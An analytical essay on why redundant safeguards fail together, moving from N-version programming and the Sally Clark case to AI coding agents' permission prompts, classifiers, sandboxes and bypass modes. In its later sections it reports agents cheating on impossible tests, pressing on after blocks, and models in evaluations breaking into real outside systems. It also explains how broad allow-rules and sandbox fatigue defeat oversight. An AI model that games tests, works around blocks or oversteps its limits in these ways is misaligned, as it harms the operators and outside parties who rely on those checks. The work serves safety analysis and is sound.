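Software engineers borrowed the idea of duplicate equipment in the 1970s. Their method, called N-version programming, is the majority vote among separately written programs that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of whether such programs fail independently.

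For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

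Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

Some of these failures came from mistakes that several programmers made independently. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification was clear about both issues, but the geometry was tricky, and programmers tended to make mistakes in the same places. Eckhardt and Lee had described this pattern a year earlier in a theory where some inputs are hard for everyone.

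Algirdas Avizienis, who had pioneered N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called it a small class project with a casual process and too little testing, and said a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own six-version study, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson answered about five years after the first results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their strongest point is that the critics had counted identical faults, while a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated. They found no sign that the six-version study had tested independence. A programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had also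 produced faults that coincided with those of a student who had none, which is evidence against blaming coincident failures on inexperience.

A NASA experiment tested 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended, on 921,000 inputs and also found that they did not fail independently. NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why the analogy with hardware is weak. Physical parts can wear out independently, but a design fault is in the program from the start and causes a failure when an input triggers it.

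One of the critics' objections was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers and the system could have noticed the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed. That is right for a missile interceptor, but other systems can stop safely. Swedish railways, for example, ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if they disagreed. The objection is stronger for AI agents than for missile defence because an agent that stops when two reviewers disagree about a deletion loses some time but no data.

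The experiment also showed that redundancy helps. A vote among three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson said that their result concerned one application and did not prove that N-version programming never works. The result still shows that nobody should claim extreme reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

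### When language models make the same mistakes

N-version programming stayed rare outside safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made code so cheap that people are trying the method again. Ron and colleagues tested 48 programs written by AI agents. Like the students' programs, these failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

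Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that language models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests are so systematically correlated that the models can be grouped into families by their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) extended this to more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

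Models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are increasingly the same ones. Some questions may have one tempting wrong answer, which would produce agreement without shared training. The reason hardly matters to someone relying on a second model to catch errors, because the second model misses the shared ones either way.

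This 60% describes which wrong answer the models choose when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor. Estimating agent mishaps instead requires knowing how often the reviewer misses an action when the agent was wrong to attempt it.

Overall accuracy can be a bad guide to that number. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and a company can choose between two reviewing models:

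- The stronger reviewer misjudges 10% of all tasks, but 40% of those the agent got wrong, because it finds the same things hard. It misses 40 errors.
- The weaker reviewer misjudges 25% of tasks, regardless of what the agent did. It misses 25 errors.

The weaker reviewer is the better safeguard here, but it interrupts work more often because it objects to 225 good results, compared with 60 for the stronger one. These figures are invented, but a company could measure both reviewers on a sample of known errors before choosing. Testing them on ordinary tasks would favour the stronger reviewer, which is the wrong choice if the goal is to avoid missed errors.

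*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found a related problem with model judges, which give higher scores to models that resemble them. Choosing a reviewer from another developer should help a little. But results on exam questions may not carry over to shell commands, and a reviewer that sees only the command, without the agent's explanation, may make quite different mistakes from the agent. These studies are a reason to measure the overlap in mistakes for each pairing of agent and reviewer, since none of them gives a value that an operator could use directly.

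### The Sally Clark case

The trial of Sally Clark shows what can happen when nobody measures dependence. In 1999 an English jury convicted Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. The defence said that both deaths were natural. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician testifying for the prosecution, cited a study that put the chance of a sudden infant death at 1 in 8,543 for a family like hers, with no smokers, a wage earner and a mother over 26. Meadow squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths, treating them as independent.

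The Royal Statistical Society objected publicly in 2001 that squaring the figure is valid only if sudden deaths occur independently within a family, and that the prosecution had offered no evidence that they do. There were good reasons to expect dependence, since brothers share genes and a home, and either could carry an unknown risk. If, for example, one such death made a second ten times as likely, the chance of both would be 1 in 7.3 million. The study had adjusted for smoking, income and age, which may have made the families in the group look alike, but it could not adjust for causes that nobody had identified.

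The Society also warned against reading 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent. It is also very rare for a mother to murder two of her children, so the jury needed to compare two unlikely explanations. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to an infection in one of the boys. The judges added that they would probably have allowed the appeal on the statistics alone if her lawyers had argued the point fully.

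A company that calls an agent's mishap a one-in-a-million coincidence also has to consider the possibility that one permissive set-up left several safeguards missing. Even if the company's figure is correct, this second explanation is often much more likely, given that the data were lost.

### Applying these methods to agents

The idea behind the beta factor also works well for AI agents, because an operator can count joint failures without knowing what caused them. The NRC's list of shared causes, which covers design, environment, maintenance and conditions of use, is useful for working out what to check. For agents, these might be a shared base model, a shared machine, one person who maintains every setting, and the same long sessions.

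But the nuclear values don't apply to AI agents. They describe near-identical parts doing the same job, while an agent's safeguards may be a permission setting, a reviewing model and a backup. The NRC's handbook usually keeps dissimilar equipment in separate groups, partly because there are few records of joint failures across such groups, and acknowledges that this can understate the risk. In 1998, for instance, the packing that seals pump shafts failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah plant, although the plant had two kinds of pump so that they would not fail together. Using the pumps' 1% for an agent's review and backups would therefore be a guess.

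Some dependence can be modeled directly, without a beta factor. Ma and colleagues distinguish between duplicate control systems that fail together and one control system whose failure disables several pieces of equipment. They recommend including the second kind explicitly in the plant model. An agent's credentials should be modeled the same way. If one key can delete both the database and its backups, the estimate should contain a single event, "the agent uses the key", that removes both.

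The age of the data is a harder problem. The NRC can pool fifteen years of pump failures because a pump from 2006 is much like one from 2020. Developers replace models and harnesses within months, and each replacement can change how often the agent makes mistakes and which ones its reviewer misses. Even the NRC is running short of events, and Ma and colleagues say the agency may need a new method.

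Very small probabilities are also impractical to establish because the tests would take too long. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence between versions when the required failure rate is extremely low. Aviation regulators, for example, want critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, and a single test machine would need 114,000 years to run that long. To support a rate of 1 mishap in 10 million agent sessions, an operator would need about 30 million sessions without a mishap, ideally before the next update.

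Dependence between safeguards is easier to measure for agents than for pumps, for two reasons. Agents run so often that many failures of a single safeguard, such as a reviewer approving a bad command, accumulate within days. An operator can also save those commands and replay them against every new model and reviewer, much as Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 programs. Each replay measures how often the model and the reviewer both miss the same command. This works for safeguards that consist of software, but a replay can't show whether the person who turned off the prompts also forgot the backups.

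## Settings and habits that remove several safeguards together

Usage data partly show how people's choices about different safeguards are related. Anthropic has published the most of this data, largely in an August 2026 article announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The company was arguing for that change, so it had a reason to make human review look bad.

### How well people review commands

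In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused the planted dangerous command. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking "yes". They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful or more trusting. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Someone who approves everything quickly probably gets through more prompts, so part of the fall may reflect which testers got past 50 prompts, rather than fatigue.

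Real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People evidently object when a request is rare and easy to understand, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm, at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

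The settings data are more useful for estimating how often review is missing altogether. Besides the 25% of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, they show these habits:

- 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever program the agent writes.
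- 62% had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic doesn't say clearly whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with an allow-rule. On the first reading, 48% of users have a practically unlimited rule, and on the second about 24% do. The 62% is also hard to use in an estimate, because it counts both someone who once saved a rule for running tests and someone who works in bypass mode every day.

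### One switch that drops several checks

Choosing bypass mode in Claude Code removes both the permission prompts and the classifier, leaving only the model's own judgement and any sandbox the user has set up.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, measured the effect of this choice on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.8% of attacks succeeded when a model reviewed the agent's actions and 19% succeeded with full access. Against three Claude models, none succeeded in auto mode and an average of 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode. Switching modes tripled the risk for one model and hardly mattered for the others, so an estimate can't use a single multiplier for "bypass mode". These figures also cover only attacks, and most of the real-world harm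 Wang and colleagues catalogued involved no attacker.

An allow-rule can have a similar effect less obviously. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. In 29% of them, the agent could run the "find" command with any options without asking. "Find" searches for files, but one of its options can run any other command on the system. Many developers who allowed it probably thought they were only allowing a search. Another 22% let the agent use the standard deletion command freely, and only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action.

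Harnesses often propose these broad rules themselves. Zhong and colleagues describe a test in which they asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex wrote a shell script to do this and offered to stop asking about the editing command it used. Accepting that offer while approving the one-word change would have let Codex edit any file in the same way without asking again.

Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow-rules because they would let commands skip the classifier, but the rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so a developer who wants to do one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. If the developer switches to manual mode and has an old rule that allows Python, the agent can run any Python script with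 no classifier check or permission prompt. The developer may not notice, because manual mode sounds like the careful option. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens.

### Defaults and copied settings

If every user of a product keeps the same default, the default can't explain why some of them lose several safeguards and others don't. It sets the probability of that loss for everyone, so changing the default changes the probability for everyone at once. Now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default, a kind of command that the classifier misses is a gap in every set-up that relies on the classifier.

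The August figures allow a rough estimate of the new default's effect. Suppose the testers were typical users and 25% of sessions stay in bypass mode. With manual prompts, a dangerous command gets through in nearly all bypass sessions and in 86% of the others, or about 90% overall. With the classifier, it gets through in only 11% of the others, which lowers the overall rate to 33%. Both overall rates are well above the 10% assumed for missing review in the four-condition example.

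A second safeguard is a working backup. For illustration, we can suppose it is missing in 30% of bypass sessions and 3.3% of the rest, which averages 10% across all sessions.

| Review outside bypass mode | Dangerous command gets through | Gets through and no backup, if independent | Gets through and no backup, with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | 90% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Classifier | 33% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

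The classifier cuts the first figure by almost two-thirds, but it cuts the joint figure that accounts for the link by only a fifth. Most of the remaining failures are in bypass sessions, which the new default doesn't apply to. Once most users have a good reviewer, the minority without one account for a much larger share of the failures, and assuming that the safeguards fail independently gives less than half the true joint figure.

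The 11% may be too low, since it comes from planted commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. But auto mode may lead people to stop using bypass mode, which is one of its purposes. That would reduce the joint figure more than a better classifier could.

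Defaults also differ between products. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses before auto mode became Claude Code's default. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent change project files without asking. Claude Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot didn't use a sandbox by default, and OpenCode didn't have one. Only OpenCode lacked both approval for file changes and a sandbox. If the two defaults were independent, we would expect two of the six products to lack both. Vendors may be using one safeguard in place of the other, but six products are far too few to tell.

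People can have the same settings even when they use different vendors. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 public repositories with configuration files for agents. The rate of exact duplicates was 10.1% after adjusting for forks (copies of whole repositories). Of the pairs of matching files, 75.5% were shared between different organisations. The 75.5% figure includes forks, and a few very popular files can dominate any count of pairs. Still, two seemingly unrelated companies may have the same gap in their safeguards because they copied the same file.

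Settings that administrators control can also spread safeguards. Garner Health, for example, used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

### Prompts that wear down the sandbox

A sandbox should still protect the user when review fails, but frustration with interruptions can lead users to give up both. Zhong and colleagues explain that sandboxes block legitimate work, such as test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Many harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, some users disable the sandbox entirely. Others tire of ordinary permission prompts and approve everything automatically.

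A sandbox that was too strict for the work, or that allowed too much within its limits, contributed to the problem in 41 of the 290 public reports, and automatic approval contributed in 80. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many reports involved both, or in how many of the 41 the user had turned the sandbox off.

The number of prompts helps explain this behaviour. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 tasks that each needed a single file operation. Claude Code asked for approval an average of 0.9 times per task, Copilot 1.3 times and Gemini CLI 2.2 times. The test program chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so a user who answered each prompt separately might have seen more. A real session can include hundreds of operations.

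Even a user who never disables the sandbox may have less protection than it seems. In another test, Zhong and colleagues asked agents to run routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as running a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Codex tried the commands in its sandbox, ran into a restriction and asked to run them outside. The approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. The sandbox fails to stop a command like this exactly when the user approves it, so an estimate that multiplies the probabilities of those two events counts one decision as two safeguards.

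Users also avoid sandboxes for reasons other than fatigue. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. People with complicated projects therefore have more reason to work without a sandbox. Those projects probably also tend to need more credentials, so a missing sandbox and a dangerous credential would occur together more often than they would by chance, but nobody seems to have measured this.

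Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system meant to reduce the prompts without giving up protection. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it asks about access to particular files instead of about commands. With YoloFS, Claude Code needed 0.4 approvals per task instead of 0.9 and succeeded just as often. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the other changes waited for the user's decision. That decision still depends on someone reading the list of changes, but the user makes it once and can see the actual effects.

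### Long sessions and earlier approvals

A long session can weaken both the written limits and the human review. Instructions lost when the harness summarised the session contributed to 28 of the 290 reports, and experiments by Ying and colleagues suggest that such losses can have large effects. In Anthropic's test, people also caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

Suppose 10% of sessions are long, and instructions disappear in 30% of those and 2% of the rest. If users miss 95% of dangerous commands in long sessions and 83% in short ones, lost instructions and a missed command coincide 4.3% of the time. Multiplying the average rates, as if the two were independent, gives 4.0%. The difference is small because users miss most dangerous commands either way. The link would matter more for a reviewer who starts out careful and then gets worse.

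Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of Claude Code's turns, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, last less than about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, but that threshold had nearly doubled over the previous three months. A session can contain many turns, and an estimate based on average sessions would be a poor guide to the longest turns.

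Auto mode has its own weak point in long sessions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Perhaps hours after the work began, the user then has to judge an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier rejects. Someone who has seen no prompts all day may well read this one carefully, but Anthropic's testers saw prompts throughout, so we can't tell from their behavior.

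Earlier approvals can also mislead the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, it took the user's approval of a similar action, or a request to "clean up" a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A habit of approving requests quickly could therefore weaken the classifier's review as well as the user's own. However, a 17% miss rate on 52 test cases amounts to only about nine misses.

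Anthropic deliberately removed another link between the agent's mistakes and the classifier's by hiding the agent's explanations and the output of its tools from the classifier, which still sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve a mistake, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. Anthropic found that hiding this information also improved the classifier's results on actions that went too far. A company choosing a reviewer could ask what information it shares with the agent, since this is easier to find out than how often the two fail together.

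### How often causes overlap in the reports

The 290 reports offer some direct evidence that failures occur together. The counts given earlier for the model (168), the harness (218) and the user's review (105) add up to 491, which is 201 more than the number of reports. If every report has at least one of these causes, then between 101 and 201 reports involved two or more. The number is 101 if as many reports as possible involved all three causes, and 201 if none did.

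By the Fréchet bounds, the model and the harness must both have contributed to at least 96 reports (168 + 218 − 290), and the harness and the user to at least 33. The model and the user may never have contributed to the same report. Zhong and colleagues publish no joint counts in the main text of their paper, but they labelled every report for all three causes, so their data should contain those counts.

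These reports include 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Many came from public bug trackers, where people are more likely to write about a flaw in the harness than about their own carelessness, so the count of 105 for the user may be low.

Even exact counts of how often two causes appear together in reports wouldn't show how closely they are linked in ordinary use. Suppose two causes each occur in 10% of sessions, independently, and either one is enough to produce a report. Of 10,000 sessions, 1,900 would lead to reports, and only 100 of those would involve both causes. Every report without the first cause would involve the second, so a reader might conclude that the two rarely occur together. If both causes were needed to produce a report, every report would involve both, and a reader might conclude the opposite, even though the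 causes are independent in both cases.

### Users who make up for a missing safeguard

Some people replace the safeguards they remove. In the autonomy study, experienced Claude Code users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic's interpretation is that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

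That is plausible, but interrupting isn't a full substitute for a prompt, which comes before the action. A deletion can finish before the user reaches the keyboard. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. An estimate would also need evidence that the sessions with automatic approval were the ones with more interruptions, which the study doesn't show.

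The trend may partly reflect the product's defaults. New users had to approve each action until they changed the setting, so some experienced users may have wanted the other option from the start and only found it later. People who keep using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conducted 18 interviews with software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. About 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. These answers suggest that people are often less careful where a mistake would do less harm, which would make missing review and serious damage coincide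 less often.

Nearly half of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but 34% had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. A deadline like that can make several safeguards fail together, because the same person is also unlikely to check backups. People may also overrate their own care. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command, though they were different people in a different situation from the respondents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

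Another interviewee relied on backups and Git, a system that records earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. This is sensible if the agent can't reach those records, but Git usually keeps them in a folder inside the project, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite that folder. If a user reviews the agent's actions less carefully because they trust Git to restore the files, one bad command could delete both the files and their earlier versions.

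Adding a safeguard can also make people less careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

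The group with rules did worst, blocking 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the people who decided on every action themselves and 54% for those with the model. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133.

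Fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because the group with rules saw about 11 prompts on average, while the group that approved everything saw 18. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the risky cases were already covered, but Yan didn't test that. The two-thirds figure is also somewhat unfair to the group with rules, since anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt. The overall blocking rates don't have that problem. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in those rates between the group with rules and the group that approved everything was statistically reliable, but the difference between the group with rules and the group with the model was not.

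If people review less carefully because they have rules, missing rules and careless review will coincide less often. More unrequested actions still went ahead, so looking only at the correlation would be misleading. An estimate has to include each safeguard's new failure rate as well as the link between them.

Yan's participants who approved every action still did far better than Anthropic's testers. They answered only a few plain-language prompts about things like money and private messages, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad shell command among many. A company that shows people fewer and clearer requests could reasonably use a figure higher than 13.6% after testing it, because 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

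### What nobody has counted together

Most of these sources measure one safeguard at a time. UpGuard, for example, warns that an agent could download a malicious program, run it and send the result to other people's projects. In its sample, 21.3% of files let the agent download from any address with the command "curl", 14.5% let it run any Python program, and 19.7% let it upload code with "git push". If these permissions were independent, about 110 of the 18,470 files (0.6%) would grant all three. The share could be as high as 14.5%, or nearly 2,700 files, if every file that allowed any Python program also allowed the other two.

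UpGuard doesn't report which it is, although anyone with the files could quickly count them. A high count seems likely, because a developer who clicks "don't ask again" for one command will probably click it for others. The sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep these files out of public repositories. Those who publish them may be less careful than most, or may just have small personal projects.

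Public configuration files are even less informative about limits. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* found explicit permission declarations in under 1% of its sample. However, only 31 cases support that figure, and the formats have no standard way to declare permissions. A file without a declaration may belong to someone who set the limits elsewhere.

Anthropic's autonomy study comes closer to measuring how often an agent's action is both irreversible and unprotected. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from other companies' agents, about 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If safeguards were as common on irreversible calls as on the rest, 0.16% of all calls, or about 1,600 in the sample, would be irreversible and unprotected. The actual number could be anywhere from zero to about 8,000,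 depending on how many of the irreversible calls had safeguards. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic warns that it tended to overstate human involvement, so the 80% is probably too high.

Anthropic plotted risk against autonomy for groups of similar tool calls and found few groups that scored high on both. Few groups scored high on risk at all, so this would be expected even if risk and autonomy were unrelated, though it might also mean that people supervise risky work more closely. Anthropic also can't reliably connect separate calls into sessions for these customers, so it can't tell whether an agent that lacked review in one call held a dangerous credential in the next.

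The best joint count for two safeguards is still the one for Anthropic's testers and its classifier, but it covers only two kinds of review. A settings file contains nothing about backups, and a record of tool calls may not show whether the tests use live data. To assess all four conditions for the same set-up, someone would have to inspect the company's machines, credentials and last attempt to restore a backup.

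## Agents that keep trying and agents that share an environment

When a command fails, the harness returns the error and the model tries something else to finish its task, as the agent at the company PocketOS did when it searched for a credential. An agent that keeps trying tends to find the places where a safeguard is missing. Because it doesn't run into safeguards at random, we couldn't work out how likely a mishap is even from a full inspection of a company's set-up.

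Suppose a usable database key lies in 2% of the places where an agent might look. An agent that looks in one place finds a key 2% of the time, but one that looks in 20 independent places finds at least one key 33% of the time. For an agent that searches this way, 33% is the right probability for the condition "a destructive credential lies within reach". The other safeguards have the same problem, since an agent that tries several routes needs only one that nobody reviews.

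### How attempts add up

Bouke models a run as a series of attempts. At each attempt, several possible endings compete, and each has a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens at that attempt if the run has lasted that long. The main endings are:

- The agent completes the task within its limits (s).
- The agent stops safely, by giving up or by asking a person (g).
- The agent causes an effect outside its limits (e).

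A fourth hazard, d, is that a monitor ends the run. If the environment blocks an attempt to overstep, the run continues until one of the endings occurs or the agent has used all K of its attempts.

If the hazards stay constant and h is their sum, the formula is:

P(out-of-scope effect within K attempts) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

The first factor is the share of endings that are out of scope. The second is the chance that the run has ended in any way by attempt K.

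Bouke works through two cases with ten attempts, no safe stopping and no monitor. In both, each attempt is as likely to finish the task properly (probability s) as to cause an out-of-scope effect (probability e). When s and e are both 0.01, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within ten attempts is about 9.1% (Bouke prints 9.2%). When both are 0.10, it is 44.6%. With unlimited attempts, both chances would reach 50%. They differ at ten attempts because 82% of runs in the first case are still going, compared with 11% in the second. A test that stops at ten attempts would make the first agent look much safer than it would be in a long session.

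If the task is impossible, s is zero. With e at 0.01 and no other way for the run to end, the chance of an out-of-scope effect is 63% after 100 attempts and rises towards 100% with more. If the agent also has a 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the chance of an out-of-scope effect never exceeds 20%, however many attempts it is allowed. Willingness to stop is therefore a separate safeguard, though lists of conditions for a mishap usually leave it out.

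The formula also gives a limit on the attempt budget. In the last example, an operator who will accept a 5% chance of an out-of-scope effect can allow five attempts, because a sixth raises the chance to 5.3%. This assumes constant hazards, which is doubtful for an agent that learns from its failures. Bouke warns that the hazards may also change if the agent knows how many attempts it has left, so a limit calculated for one budget may not apply to another.

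Two evaluations that Bouke reviewed help show how much it matters whether an agent stops. ImpossibleBench sets coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person. It is unclear from the totals whether GPT-5 stopped more often, tried to cheat less often, or both. In *Permission Denied*, strict permissions blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials, and some agents then kept going until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

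### Trying to overstep and getting through

Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope effect into two factors:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt through. This is the chain rule again, and it is exact only if both factors refer to the same point in a run with the same history. So b must be the chance of getting through given what this agent has seen and the particular attempt it has chosen.

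Multiplying the overall averages can give the wrong answer here, as it did with permissive and careful set-ups. Suppose half of all attempts come early in a run, when the agent tries to overstep 1% of the time and would get through in 10% of those cases. The other half come later, after some failures, when the agent tries to overstep 19% of the time and has learned enough to get through in half of those cases. The overall averages are 10% for a and 30% for b, and their product is 3%. The true rate is 4.8%, because the agent tries to overstep mostly later in the run, when it is more likely to get through.

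Multiplying the averages can also give an answer that is too high. If the agent tries the easiest routes first and only the hard ones remain later, the two values of b swap places and the true rate is 1.2%.

An operator can avoid this by counting both factors in the same runs. In the first version of the example, 48% of the agents' own attempts got through, and 10% × 48% gives the correct 4.8%. A separate security test of the sandbox wouldn't give the 48% figure, because the testers would choose their own routes at their own times.

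Few evaluations contain these counts. Bouke gives two that measured both factors in the same runs. In one, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in a violation. In the other, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt, but only 3 succeeded. The agents attempted violations at similar rates, and most of the difference in harm came from the environment.

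A clean result can therefore be very weak evidence about the agent. Another study found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, whether the model used little or much reasoning effort. But the harness blocked the prohibited tools, so b was zero and no violation was possible, whatever the value of a.

The two factors also affect each other. If an operator closes one route, b falls for that route, but the agent may make more attempts elsewhere. Bouke says the split doesn't cleanly separate what the agent causes from what the environment causes, so an operator who halves b shouldn't assume that a will stay the same.

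### Twenty-two incidents, some with the same origin

Bouke also audited 22 public incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent acted or tried to act outside its limits. In 19 of them, the agent had open network access, usually from an environment that its operators meant to isolate. According to 13 of the reports, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help, and five reports contain no mention of stopping. In at least six incidents, the agent couldn't complete its task within its limits.

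These figures fit the idea of an agent that keeps trying until it finds a gap, but, like all incident data, they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. The reports also don't include the number of blocked attempts, so nobody can work out a or b from them. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary use. The rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training.

The coding is uncertain too. One auditor extracted the answers, and a second repeated part of the work without seeing the first auditor's answers. They agreed about safe stopping in 77% of incidents, but agreed about whether the task was possible in only 55%. In most of those disagreements, one auditor inferred an answer and the other put "unknown".

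The incidents also aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because at least six took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, and had left internet access on. As a result, models from several developers attacked the real site. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers whose models compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, and Bouke's list adds Google's Gemini.

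Irregular's results also give some support to the view that these events are rare. Such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. It later found a seventh run, and a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds found nothing else as serious.

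So the chance per run was low even with the network open by mistake. But four of the seven runs were repeats of the same evaluation, and all four attacked the same target. Seven independent accidents among so many transcripts would rarely cluster like that. Each run also involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a tiny hazard per attempt had time to add up.

One of the seven runs shows why an agent's readiness to stop isn't enough. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into outside systems. In Bouke's terms, the agent had a tendency to stop, but g was zero because the harness didn't carry out the request.

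Another model did stop its attack when it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. The original run alone would have given much too favourable an impression of the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

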